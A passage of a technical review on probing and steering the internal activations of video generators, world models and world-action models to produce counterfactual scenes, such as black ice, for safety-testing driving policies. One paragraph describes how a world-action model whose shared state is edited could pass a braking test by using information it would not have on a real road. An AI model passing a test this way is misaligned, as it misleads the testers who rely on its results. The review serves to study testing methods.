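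Those numbers are less impressive than they look. The plausibility judgement is the output of the layer-5 probe, not of VideoMAE itself, and the equation above guarantees that a large enough push along the probe's direction will change it. Alam also found that pushes at layers 6 to 11 had no effect, and took this as evidence that the physics is localised earlier. But those layers come after the probe, so pushing them could not have changed its output. The finding that pushes at layers 0 to 4 changed the probe's output is more informative, because it means that the layers in between did not erase them.

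Neither experiment produced a scene in which a driving policy could act. Steering an encoder changes its representation of an existing video, and a policy that takes camera images can't use that representation. Alam suggests decoding the edited states into video as a next step.

### Reversing a rolling ball in generated video

Generators produce frames, so researchers can check an edit by watching the resulting video. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) probed and steered three openly available generators, Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0, each of which generates a clip from a single image. For the probes, they rendered 200 clips each of a rolling ball, a collision and a ball in flight, added a controlled amount of noise, and recorded the generators' activations during denoising.

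| | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe R² for speed | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Probe R² for gravity | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Probe R² for total momentum in a collision | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Left-rolling balls that steering sent right | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Left-rolling balls that a text prompt sent right | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Left-rolling balls that the reversed push sent right | 0% | 0% | 0% |
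| Balls still rolling left after the reversed push | 77% | 50% | 33% |

The probe scores in the table come from tokens on and just around the balls. For a single ball, these make up 1–2% of all tokens, yet they give better readings of speed and gravity than an average over the whole clip. Gravity is the most interesting case for a tester because, like friction, it can be inferred only from motion. However, the simulated values were between 0.14 and 0.26 m/s², about a fiftieth of Earth's gravity. Momentum is harder to interpret because all the balls had the same density, so a probe could have approximated it by combining visible size with speed.

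When Kneifl and colleagues changed the floor, the object, the camera angle or the number of balls, the existing probes often gave badly wrong values, though their readings usually still rose and fell with the true ones. Correcting the scale and offset with ten labelled clips from the new scene brought the median R² back to about 0.9 in Wan and CogVideoX, but only to 0.3 in Open-Sora. A tester who wants a friction coefficient of 0.3, and not just a slippery road, may therefore have to recalibrate the size of the push for each new kind of scene.

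The steering test started with an image of a ball at rest and a text prompt saying it would roll out of the left or right edge of the frame, so the random seed determined the direction. The researchers took 52 seeds that sent the ball left and, at one layer, rotated each token's activation about a quarter of the way towards a direction for rightward motion, during only the first 10 of 40 noise-removal steps. An object tracker measured which way the ball went in the finished clip, so the evidence no longer depended on a probe.

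Steering worked in all three generators, though in fewer than half of the cases. In CogVideoX and Open-Sora, it worked far more often than prompting for the ball to roll right. In Wan, the gap between 45% and 30% could be due to chance, with only 52 seeds, and so could the differences between the steering rates of the three generators.

The reversed push shows that not every push of this size sends the ball right. But because it pushes against rightward motion, it doesn't measure how many balls turn right merely because the generator was disturbed. A random push of the same strength would test that better. The last row of the table also suggests that the reversed push does considerable damage. It should have reinforced the ball's leftward motion, yet in Open-Sora the tracker could no longer confirm that motion in two-thirds of the clips. The ball moved vertically or ambiguously, or the video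 broke down or gained new objects. In a safety test, any of these could cause a crash unrelated to the intended change.

Even a clean reversal would be an easier edit than the one in the braking example. The ball starts at rest and the generator readily produces both outcomes, so steering only has to favour one. Steering also acts on all frames together while they are still mostly noise, and nothing keeps the early part of the clip fixed.

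### Why the other variables did not move

Kneifl and colleagues could steer only direction, because of the form of the probe. For direction, they fit a probe with a separate set of weights for every token, so the steering push could differ from place to place. An 81-frame clip in Wan has 32,760 tokens of 5,120 numbers each, so such a probe has about 168 million weights. A few hundred clips are very little data for that, and probes of this size for other properties failed.

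The accurate probes for speed and gravity used averages over tokens, and an average yields only a single vector. When the researchers added one such vector to every token, weak pushes had no reliable effect, and stronger ones smeared the picture or made the whole scene drift before the ball changed course. They attribute this to the ball occupying only a handful of tokens, so that a stronger push mostly disturbs the background. In one measurement, averaging over the clip kept about 3% of the signal that distinguishes one direction from the other.

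The natural remedy is to push only the tokens on the object. The researchers know where those are in a simulated clip, but in a clip still being generated they would have to track an object that has barely emerged from the noise. They leave this problem open. Friction would be harder still, because it is a property of the contact between tyre and road, and it isn't obvious which tokens would represent it.

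The experiments don't show whether the generators represent friction, because the rolling ball kept a constant speed and never slipped, the collisions were frictionless, and the study left out all processes that dissipate energy. The paper names friction, along with stiffness and viscosity, as a direct extension. The gravity scores make it reasonable to hope that a probe would find friction in clips where things skid, but the failure to steer gravity is a reason to expect trouble steering friction.

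Steering worked at block 21 of 40 in Wan, block 3 of 42 in CogVideoX and block 16 of 57 in Open-Sora, which doesn't suggest a simple rule for choosing a block. *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* (2026) mainly edits the numerical form of the text prompt, which the generator uses at every layer, instead of the video tokens, because this steers more effectively. But this is close to changing a conditioning input, and it probably shares a limitation of text prompts, which is that it's hard to specify a force or a friction coefficient in words.

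### World models for games

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) examined two models that are closer to a closed-loop test than a generator that makes one clip at a time, because an agent can act inside them. IRIS is a transformer that represents each frame of a game as 16 tokens and predicts the next tokens. DIAMOND generates frames by removing noise. Both had learned the Atari games Breakout and Pong from recorded play.

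In Breakout, the best linear probes read the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND. Probes on both models did better in Pong, where the picture is simpler. They read the position of the player's paddle almost perfectly, but a probe could also do that from the raw pixels.

Zhang then pushed IRIS's activations along the probe directions for Breakout and measured how much its predictions changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The size of the push and the size of the change were correlated at about 0.97, which Zhang takes as confirmation that the model uses these directions.

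This correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a random direction could score just as well. For small pushes along almost any direction that affects a smooth model, the divergence grows roughly as α². If the values of α are spread evenly from zero upwards, the correlation between α and α² is √(15/16), or 0.97. Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The pushes towards a different ball position also changed the predictions very little, about a sixteenth as much as those for the paddle.

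A tester would want to know whether the predicted ball appears in the requested place and then bounces correctly. Zhang did not check this, but *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) compares velocity edits in a small recurrent model with the true outcome from a simulator.

### When one network both predicts and acts

Robotics researchers have traditionally trained the world model separately from the policy. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) contrasts this with world-action models, which learn to predict future states and actions together. Some use one network for both. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes others in which a video model generates what should happen next and a second module computes the movements to achieve it.

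Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, steered three such models on simulated manipulation tasks to make the robots more reliable, not to create dangerous scenes. They changed the camera angle, the starting position of the gripper or the amount of noise in the images, and recorded how the activations differed from those in a normal run. They then added the average difference to the activations, in the direction of the normal run, to try to cancel the disturbance. Camera angle, gripper position and image noise are not physical variables like mass or friction.

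On one group of tasks with noisy images, this raised Cosmos-Policy's success rate from 27% to 67%. In LingBot-VA, the same type of edit lowered the success rate from 59% to 38%. The researchers had expected a difference because, when they reduced the activations to three dimensions, normal and disturbed runs formed separate groups in Cosmos-Policy but hardly did so in LingBot-VA. Across models and tasks, clearer separation went with larger gains from steering. A tester could check for this separation before attempting an edit, though it may not predict the effect of steering as well for physical variables.

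Part of the damage in LingBot-VA came from steering too strongly. Hong and colleagues also built a controller that measures how far the activation is from its intended value and adds only the correction needed. With this controller, success on the noisy tasks was 56%, close to the 59% without steering. A fixed α has a similar weakness in safety tests, since the same steering strength may be too small in one scene and too large in another.

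The important result for a tester is that the edits changed the robots' actions. The model computes both the predicted scene, g(h), and the action, k(h), from a shared internal state h, so replacing h with h + αd changes both. In an ordinary simulated test, the policy is a separate function π that receives the predicted scene, so the edit can affect its action, π(g(h + αd)), only through that scene.

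In world-action models, changing only the generated scene still changes the actions. *LoRN* (2026) trained a small controller to choose the random noise from which these models generate their video, but not the noise for the actions. Average success over ten combinations of model and task rose from 43% to 69%.

Suppose that a world-action model drives the car in the braking example, and the tester lowers friction in the shared state to simulate black ice. The network that controls braking also uses that state, so it may slow the car before there is anything to see. If the car has slowed to 13.3 m/s by the time the pedestrian is 30 m away, it can stop even at a friction coefficient of 0.3. It would then pass the test by using information it would not have on a real road. The edit could also disrupt the braking output directly. If that caused a collision, the tester could wrongly attribute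 it to the ice.

The tester can avoid this by running two copies of the network. One copy, which the tester edits, generates the scene, and an unedited copy drives the car. The driving copy receives only the resulting frames, and the actions it chooses go back to the first copy. It then detects the ice when the car starts to slide, as it should. But both copies learned from the same data, so if the network wrongly predicts that cars stop quickly on ice, the simulated car may stop as quickly as the driving copy predicts.

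## Experiments in which the true counterfactual outcome is known

An engineered simulator can run the same near miss twice with only the friction changed, which nobody can do when filming real events. Researchers run a simulated scene once as it is and once with one variable changed, keeping the starting state and any random disturbances the same. The second run gives the true outcome of the change under the simulator's physics. They then make the same change in a world model and compare its rollout with the second run.

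The unchanged run also provides a baseline for calculating how large the effect should be. In the braking example, packed snow adds 21.8 m to the car's 16.4 m stopping distance on dry asphalt. If the car in an edited rollout stops after 25 m, the model has reproduced only 39% of the effect. Reporting the error alone can hide a failure to reproduce the effect. Lowering the friction coefficient from 0.7 to 0.6 adds less than 3 m, so a model that did not respond to the edit at all would still be off by less than 3 m.

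The CARLA study by Zhang and colleagues uses a score of this kind. They set its zero using a third run of each scene, which had the new trajectory but left out the event, such as a car emerging from a side street. Even so, part of a model's score can come from the camera's motion rather than the event. When the camera car speeds up behind another car, the other car grows larger in the picture whether or not it brakes. Vista scored 0.50 in these braking cases, against 0.29 for cars emerging from side streets. Zhang and colleagues treat the braking cases as a confounded control.

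An edit to the internal state also needs the usual controls: a rollout with no edit and one with a random edit of the same size. Testers can apply the edit to the wrong object, or at the wrong time, to check whether it is as specific as they intended.

### Two colliding discs

Yang Liu and Yuming Chen of Fudan University used all of these controls in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. Their simulator moves two discs around a square arena, where they bounce off the walls and each other without friction. The world model is a recurrent network with about 500,000 parameters that carries 192 numbers from one step to the next. It receives the discs' positions and velocities, as slightly noisy numbers rather than images, for the first five steps and again at the moment of the edit.

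In the main test, the edit at step 7 changes one disc's horizontal or vertical velocity by 0.066, 0.132 or 0.264, up or down, and leaves everything else at that step unchanged. For comparison, the fastest disc after an edit moves at about 0.67. The model then predicts 12 more steps with no further input, long enough for a disc at that speed to travel about four times its diameter.

Liu and Chen first checked that the model could predict the changed scene by giving it the new velocity through its ordinary input and letting it run. In each test of the three models they trained for the final evaluation, at least 92% of these rollouts stayed within the limits they had set. Without this check, a failed edit might only mean that the model couldn't handle the new velocity.

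They then built the edit in four steps:

1. **Record the differences.** For 1,024 training scenes, they saved the internal state h after the original input and the state h′ after the input with the changed velocity. The difference is Δh = h′ − h.
2. **Find the main directions.** They stacked the differences into a matrix D with 1,024 rows and 192 columns and applied a singular value decomposition, D = LΣVᵀ. This finds the direction that accounts for as much of the differences as possible, then the next best direction at right angles to it, and so on. The first r directions form a matrix U.
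3. **Learn to translate a request into an edit.** A vector x holds 12 numbers, four for the requested velocity change and eight for the discs' current positions and velocities. An affine map (a linear map plus a constant) turns x into r coefficients, c = Wᵀx + b. They chose W and b to bring c close to Uᵀ Δh, the true difference expressed in the r directions, with a small penalty on large weights.
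4. **Edit once.** In a new scene, they replaced h with h + Uc and let the model run for 12 steps without correcting it again.

In the new scene, the map doesn't use h′, so the edit doesn't depend on first computing the state it is meant to reproduce.

### How well the velocity edits worked

The tests covered two groups of scenes: those where the discs never collide, with or without the change, and those where they collide in the original run and the change noticeably alters what follows. Each case had to stay within limits on five measures: the edited velocity, derived quantities such as the distance between the discs, the later trajectory, the values that should not have changed, and agreement with the simulator's laws of motion. A model passed a group if at least 80% of cases met all five limits, the typical errors were within the limits, and the controls behaved as expected.

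Liu and Chen tried between 1 and 32 directions on three development models. One and two directions failed, and four was the smallest number that passed, though they didn't try three. They then fixed every setting and trained three new models, each of which needed its own directions and map.

| Fresh model | Cases passed, no collision | Cases passed, collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
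| 2 | 100% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% |

Two of the three passed both groups, which met the rule set in advance. Random edits of the same size passed in none of the three, and the no-edit, wrong-object and wrong-time controls also behaved as they should. The method also worked for edits at any step from 5 to 9, even when reusing the directions and map from step 7.

It is not very surprising that there are four directions, because the two discs have four velocity components in total, and one or two directions can't represent four independent changes. Liu and Chen caution that the four directions need not match the four components one for one. Four is still far fewer than the dozens of dimensions that Joseph and colleagues had to edit to change motion direction in V-JEPA 2, a much larger model that starts from pixels.

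The pass rates need careful interpretation because the error limits are loose compared with the edits. The published scales and thresholds allow an error in the edited velocity of about 0.14 to 0.16 in the no-collision group and 0.17 to 0.19 in the collision group. Two of the three edit sizes, 0.066 and 0.132, are smaller than that. In the no-collision group, a perfect prediction of the *unedited* scene would meet all five limits at both sizes, unless a wall got in the way.

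If the three sizes were equally common, making no edit could therefore pass up to two-thirds of the cases. The no-edit control still fails because this is below 80%, but two-thirds is a better baseline for the table than zero. On the same assumption, at least 60% of the largest edits must have worked in the first model's no-collision group, and all of them must have worked in the second model's. The third model could have reached 71% with only 13% of the largest edits working. The second model's result is the best evidence that one edit can produce the correct future.

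### Why the position edits failed

Liu and Chen also tried moving one disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 without changing its velocity. At every distance, the edited rollouts passed the basic accuracy test in all three development models, but so did rollouts with no edit and those with a random edit. The comparison with an edit to the wrong disc failed in all three models, so there was no evidence that the intended edit had a specific effect.

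The shifts may have been too small for the test. If the limits were the same as for velocity, a position could be wrong by about 0.22 or more and still pass, but the largest shift was 0.20. A position error also stays constant until something collides, whereas a velocity error of 0.264 grows into a position error of about 0.8 over the 12 steps. Liu and Chen don't conclude that the model lacks information about position or that a better edit would fail.

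A shift of 0.20 is still 40% of a disc's diameter, enough to turn some hits into misses, so a safety test would need much tighter limits. The theoretical case for steering is strongest for position, but this experiment does not establish whether steering position works.

### Does the edit go beyond the training data?

The disc experiment is weak evidence that steering can produce scenes nobody has recorded, because Liu and Chen trained the main models on counterfactual examples. Half of the trajectories in each training batch were ordinary, and in the other half one velocity suddenly changed. The edit therefore triggered a response the model had already been trained to produce.

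Liu and Chen also tested changes to both velocity components of the same disc at once, using models and maps trained only on single changes. For the median model, 90% of the edited rollouts passed, compared with 97% when the model received the new velocities through its ordinary input. This is generalisation, but a modest step, because the combined changes were no larger overall than the single ones and ordinary training data already include many discs moving diagonally.

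A model trained only on ordinary trajectories would be closer to what a tester has. Liu and Chen also trained such models, and the median one passed 88% of the two-component tests when they changed the velocities through its input. This shows that a model can sometimes handle a sudden change without counterfactual training. They did not try editing the internal state of these models, so the result does not show that a tester can cause the change that way.

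A tester in this environment wouldn't need to edit the internal state, because entering a different velocity works better. The edit also requires the discs' true positions and velocities, which the simulator supplies to the map. With camera video, a tester would have to estimate them first.

A more basic difference between friction and velocity is that friction is a property of the scene that should stay the same and affect every later step, while velocity is part of the current state, which the model updates at every step. In the disc model, only about 2% of an edit's effect remained in the original four directions after one step, according to a linear approximation of the dynamics, and the rest had spread through the other dimensions. This is harmless for velocity because the new motion continues, but an edit to friction would have to leave a trace that keeps changing how the car brakes.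 The disc simulator has no friction, and its collisions behave as if the discs had equal mass, so the model did not need to store either property to predict the discs' motion.

A tester could try to adapt the method by simulating pairs of stops at friction coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 and recording the differences in the model's internal state. The model's representation of a slippery road would then come from the simulator. The edit could be useful for realistic streets that the simulator can't reproduce, but only if it carried over from simulated video to real video. Liu and Chen's experiment didn't test this, because it used numeric inputs and a single simulator.

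### Models with variables built in

Researchers can design a model with a dedicated place for a variable such as velocity, rather than searching for it in a trained network. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (Ding, Lai and colleagues, 2026) adds a module between the part of a model that encodes the scene and the part that predicts the next state. The module rearranges the internal state into variables connected by arrows, such as an arrow from one body's position to another's velocity.

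A matrix A stores the strengths of the arrows. To prevent loops, training includes the penalty

tr(exp(A ∘ A)) − d,

where A ∘ A squares each entry of A and d is the number of variables. The matrix exponential adds up chains of arrows of every length, and the trace (tr) counts those that return to their starting point. Without loops, the trace equals d and the penalty is zero. Another term, ‖g(z̃) − s‖², rewards the module's output z̃ if a small network g can turn it into the simulator's true state s. For three bodies moving under gravity, for example, s contains positions and velocities. This is what connects the variables to named physical quantities, and the model needs s only during training.

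Ding and colleagues tested eight world models with and without the module. The models combined four architectures (autoencoders, variational autoencoders, graph networks and modular networks) with two training objectives. The tests used four simulated benchmarks: the three-body system, pushing flat shapes, pushing blocks and a simplified chemistry task. In each test, the simulator changed a variable and computed what would happen next, and the model had to rank this true outcome first among several candidates.

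On the three-body benchmark, the module raised the average success rate from 12% to 24%. Two of the eight models improved from about 11% to 41%, while one did not improve. Across all four benchmarks, the module raised the score in 21 of 32 comparisons, lowered it in 10 and left one unchanged. In the chemistry task, one autoencoder's score fell from 53% to 36%. The module also sometimes made ordinary prediction worse. For example, one modular network's accuracy on unchanged chemistry scenes fell from 99.5% to 16%.

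A second measure, the average of 1 divided by the true outcome's rank, helps to explain the low scores. One graph network without the module ranked the true outcome first in only 11% of cases, yet its average was 0.535, so the true outcome must have come second in nearly all the other cases. The outcome ranked above it was probably that of the unchanged scene, which would mean that the model mostly ignored the intervention.

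The evidence that the arrows caused the improvement is weak. In a separate comparison on the three-body task, a graph network scored 11.5% with its original training and 31% with the module and a new three-stage training schedule. When Ding and colleagues removed the module but kept the new training, the network still scored 27.7%, so about five-sixths of the gain remained without the built-in variables. In the main comparison, the same type of network scored only 15% with the module, so the training settings seem to matter a great deal.

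A fixed set of arrows also suits robots poorly, because which objects are in contact changes over time. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proposes a model that draws new arrows for each action. Suppose a robot pushes a red block into a blue one. The graph has an arrow from the gripper to the red block and another from the red block to the blue one. If the robot grasps the red block instead, the second arrow may disappear, and the model should predict that the blue block stays where it was.

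WhatIf reserves separate parts of its internal state for properties of the whole scene, properties of each object such as mass, and properties of each pair of objects such as friction. It infers these, together with any random disturbance, from what happened after the recorded action. Call the result ξ. To predict the outcome of another action a′, it computes

Ŝ(a′) = S + Φ(ξ, a′) − Φ(ξ, a),

where S is the observed outcome, a the recorded action and Φ the model's prediction from the same history. This resembles the correction in *Counterfactual World Models*, but here the predicted effect of changing the action can depend on the particular scene. If the inferred friction is low, for instance, a harder push can send the block further than it would on an average surface.

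The separate parts don't guarantee that the model stores the right quantities in them. Ordinary recordings aren't enough to determine which disturbance goes with which alternative outcome, so Yang and colleagues add a consistency check during training. The model predicts the outcome of another action, infers ξ again from that prediction, and must recover the original outcome. This discourages it from encoding information about the action in ξ. However, a model that consistently mixed mass with friction could still pass the check.

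WhatIf has a design and a test plan but so far no experimental results. The plan is to compare it with CausalVAE, models without causal structure and several others. The tests would copy a simulated scene, run different actions with the same random seed, and report results separately for masses and frictions inside and outside the training range. Comparing results inside and outside that range would show whether a built-in variable lets testers go beyond the training data.

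### Are built-in variables safer to edit?

The tester knows where to find a built-in variable, and has some reason to trust its scale if training has matched it to a simulator's true state. The prediction may still not follow the variable correctly, as the drag results from PokeWorld showed.

Information can also bypass the built-in variable. In the last stage of training, CausalVAE feeds the predictor a mixture,

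(1 − α)z + αz̃,

where z is the original internal state, z̃ is the version rebuilt from the named variables, and α is between 0 and 1. Suppose that a tester changes a body's velocity in z̃ but not in z. If α is 0.3, only 30% of the change reaches the predictor directly, along with 70% of the old state. The mixture may then represent neither the old scene nor the new one. The model relies on this arrangement, because turning off the gate that controls the mixture cut its accuracy on unchanged scenes from 91% to 1.3%.

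A third approach gives the model an input for hidden properties without specifying what those properties are. In *T2-z*, Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2026) give a video world model 32 extra input numbers for each environment. During training, they alternate between updating the model and updating these numbers, holding the other fixed. Since the numbers are the only part of the model that can differ between environments, they come to represent whatever makes the same action turn out differently, such as friction or mass.

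In a new environment, the method uses one or two trials to adjust the 32 numbers until the model reproduces those trials. The model can then predict the results of other actions. Across seven simulated settings, including different frictions, gravities and masses, the method cut the average error in predicting the objects' behaviour from 12.86 to 4.80, on a measure that combines pixels, degrees and lamp errors. The share of tasks in which the model chose a successful action rose from 38% to 74%. In a plot of the learned numbers, environments with similar hidden properties lay close together, even across 30 different backgrounds.

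This is the most encouraging evidence for friction, because the model predicts different outcomes for scenes that look the same. The 32 numbers are a conditioning input, so the model may handle changes to them better than changes to its activations. But Zhou and colleagues recover the numbers from trials, whereas a tester wants to choose them. A tester could fit them on surfaces with friction coefficients of 0.2 and 0.4 and take the midpoint, but the midpoint might not behave like 0.3. This would be straightforward to check against a simulator run at 0.3.

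Built-in variables are easier to edit, but little evidence yet shows that they are safer. The scores for CausalVAE measure whether a model can find the right outcome, but not what else changes when someone edits one of its variables. The fairest comparison would apply Liu and Chen's controls to a built-in variable and a discovered one in the same scenes.

### Dangerous actions that a model calls safe

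A small error in a trajectory can matter a great deal, but only if it changes the verdict. In Liu and Chen's collision group, the discs collide in the original run, but the edit doesn't have to prevent that collision or even change its timing. A high score on this group therefore doesn't show that the model can distinguish a hit from a near miss.

The false-safe rate, the share of dangerous actions that a model labels safe, is more relevant to a safety test than overall accuracy. Suppose a simulator shows that 20 out of 1,000 actions lead to a crash. A model that labels all 1,000 safe is 98% accurate but has a false-safe rate of 100%. Testers must also count false alarms, because a model that labels every action dangerous has a false-safe rate of zero. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, for example, checks how often its crash-trained model predicts collisions in routine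 driving, and describes that rate as relatively low.

*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Counter-factual Safety in Automated Driving*, listed by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measures false-safe decisions in the MetaDrive driving simulator. For each recorded driving state, the benchmark records what would have happened over a short period under the routes and speeds a planner could have chosen, so it covers dangerous actions that the recorded driver never took.

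The researchers extended a world model with explicit risk variables and penalties for breaking driving rules. They also trained it to rank possible actions by danger and added a safety filter that can reject an action. In an initial test, models trained only on positive examples achieved very low validation loss but still classified many dangerous actions as safe. Training with the rule-based penalties substantially reduced these errors on held-out scenes, though the abstract gives no rates. Low average prediction error is therefore not enough to show that a simulator can identify dangerous actions.

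*RISE* (2026) studies a related problem, how well a driving model distinguishes dangerous futures from safe ones. It reports the AUC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen dangerous future as riskier than a randomly chosen safe one. Without counterfactual training data, the model's AUC was between 0.49 and 0.52 for predictions one to four seconds ahead, about the same as random guessing. After training on CounterDrive, a dataset of counterfactual driving, the AUC rose to between 0.93 and 0.96.

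That is a large improvement, but the test scenes were held-out examples of the same kind of counterfactual data used in training. Like the disc experiment, the result shows that a model can learn from examples of what would have happened, but not that it would recognise a danger missing from those examples. A tester interested in black ice would learn more by leaving every slippery road out of training, steering the model towards a friction coefficient of 0.3, and counting how many of the simulator's crashes the model misses.

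## Off-manifold states: how edits produce them and how to detect them

A tester who distrusts a steered scene may call it unrealistic, but that word covers three different conditions. The scene may be rare but possible. The internal state may be off-manifold, unlike any that real input produces. Or the output may break the laws of physics. Each can occur without the other two:

- A camera films a car travelling at 30 m/s only 30 m behind a lorry. The scene is rare, but the internal state comes from real input, and the model may predict the next second correctly.
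- In the earlier example of p and q, two numbers that both track a car's speed, raising only q, which the later layers ignore, creates an off-manifold state. The model still predicts an ordinary car at an ordinary speed.
- A model receives an everyday clip and, without any edit, predicts that a car stops from 15 m/s in 5 m. That would take a friction coefficient of about 2.3, far more than a road tyre can provide.

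The usual evidence that a state is off-manifold is its distance from the states that recorded driving produces. This evidence is less reliable for the rare scenes that safety testers want, because a correct state for a scene nobody has recorded may be just as far away.

### The dangerous edit is also the unusual one

Suppose, with invented figures, that recorded cars average 20 m/s with a standard deviation of 5, that the gap to the vehicle in front averages 30 m with a standard deviation of 10, and that the correlation between speed and gap is 0.9. Let s and g be the standardised speed and gap, meaning the number of standard deviations above average. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a combination is, given the correlation ρ:

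D = √[(s² − 2ρsg + g²) / (1 − ρ²)].

A tester starts from the average scene and raises the speed by 2 standard deviations, to 30 m/s. If the gap stays at 30 m, s = 2, g = 0 and D = √(4/0.19), or about 4.6. If the gap grows to 48 m (g = 1.8), as it usually does at that speed, D is 2.0. For normally distributed data, about one recorded moment in 37,000 is at least as unusual as the 30 m gap at this speed, compared with about one in seven for the 48 m gap.

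The shorter gap makes the better test. If the vehicle in front brakes as hard as the car can, a driver who takes a second to react uses up the whole 30 m. With a gap of 48 m, 18 m would remain. A filter that accepts distances up to 3 keeps the safe scene and rejects the dangerous one. (STRIVE, a scenario-search method for driving, relaxes its learned prior for this reason.)

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the networks that score language models' answers, by default flags any edited activation whose Mahalanobis distance exceeds 2. The cut-off must depend on the number of dimensions, because a typical state made up of 192 normally distributed numbers has a Mahalanobis distance of about √192, or 14, from the average.

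### Correlated features and curved paths

Kneifl and colleagues note that activation steering is well established in language models but has only begun to spread to video generators. Most of the evidence about its failures therefore comes from language models.

One common failure is to change a feature without changing the features correlated with it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this is hard to avoid when an edit copies individual numbers from one state into another. Suppose real states fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge, but taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. They prove that, among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to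 the axes always contains the results of such swaps. Speed and gap fill a tilted ellipse, so swapping their values between real states can produce a state outside it.

Grant and colleagues also measured three editing methods in language models. One adds the average difference between two groups of states, another replaces a state with a reconstruction from a separate network, and the third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns which part of a state to copy from another run. With all three, the edited states differed from natural ones by more than natural states differed from one another. An edited state can therefore still be unnatural even when the edit succeeds in changing the output, though this doesn't show that the edits gave wrong results.

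Even a few correlated features can lie on a curve, and steering in a straight line then moves the model's state off it. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's states for the days of the week form a loop. They steered the model from one day to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along a curve fitted to the natural states. The model's most likely answer moved through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line.

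They also measured how far the outputs strayed from the unedited model's along each path. For weekdays, the total was 0.93 on the straight line and 0.34 on the curve. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, the straight line's total was on average 2.8 times the curve's. When they searched for edits that would make the outputs change naturally, the edits they found followed the curve more closely than the line, so the curve is not just a convenient choice.

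The same study includes a small visual world model that predicts frames of Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car must build up momentum to get out of a valley. Wurgaft and colleagues steered the car's position from one side of the valley floor to a point up the hill. When they steered along the straight path, the decoded frames showed a blurred car, or one with no clear position, which then jumped to the end point. When they steered along the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill.

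The frames are better evidence than the position measure, which depends on how close the edited state is to the average states that define the curve. Any edit that stays on the curve will therefore score well, whatever the model does next. The experiment also changes only position, and the frames along the path don't show whether the car would then roll correctly.

Pushing a model's state in a straight line can change more than the intended quantity. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a language model that was predicting numbers from a normal distribution, pushing its states from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 700. When the mean reached 500, the variance was too large. A similar edit to raise a car's speed could also make the speed more uncertain. *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that the best direction in one region of a model's activation space can differ substantially from the best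 direction overall, so a push that works on the average scene may be wrong for the scene being tested.

Following a curve helps only where there are natural states to fit it to. If the recordings cover friction coefficients from 0.5 to 0.8, extending the curve to 0.3 is a guess. A large push can also move a state away from the natural ones. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes in its model that a state becomes steadily less valid as a push carries it further off the manifold. This is a cautious assumption for a tester to adopt, given that some researchers multiply features by as much as 15, as Grant and colleagues point out.

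### The right output from the wrong pathway

An edit can produce exactly the requested output by using connections that real input never activates. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a network with three hidden units that shows how. For an input x, the units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

The first unit has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always zero, so it is dormant. The third does affect the output.

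Suppose x is a car's speed, 15 m/s, and a tester wants to change it to 20. Copying the third unit, which normally carries the speed, from a run at 20 m/s gives the right output. Copying along the combined direction of the first two units also does, because it changes the state from (15, 0, 15) to (17.5, 2.5, 15), and the output becomes 2 × 2.5 + 15 = 20. But the third unit still holds 15. If another part of the network uses that unit to calculate braking on dry asphalt, it will stop the car after 16.4 m, although a car at 20 m/s needs 29.1 m.

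Makelov and colleagues found what looks like the same effect in the language model GPT-2 Small, on sentences where it must work out which of two people receives something. They used DAS to find a direction in one layer that appeared to store the order of the names. Copying only the activation's component along that direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name, while copying the whole layer strengthened the preference by 8%. When they took out the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the main stream of activations, which all layers share, passed the same check, because its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

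In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this check also rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, it leaves only 20% of the effect of copying the third unit, which Makelov and colleagues themselves treat as the faithful route. Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the edit changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. They think the phenomenon reflects how networks spread information over many units and is not an illusion.

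A tester still needs the rest of the rollout to agree with the edited speed, so their objection to the check, though sound, doesn't remove the problem. An unusual pathway can also behave well in one scene and badly in the next. Grant and colleagues give an example in which an edited state produces the intended answer while a context value stays below 0.75. Above 0.75, it produces a third, unintended answer, which natural states produce only when the value exceeds 1. Checking the edit in a few ordinary scenes could miss this failure.

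Training an edit for maximum effect makes such pathways more likely. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares learned edits with copying the entire state from another run. The copy involves no training, so it shows what the network itself produces. On CausalGym, a benchmark for language models, the median score for DAS, which learns its edits, is two to three times that of the whole-state copy.

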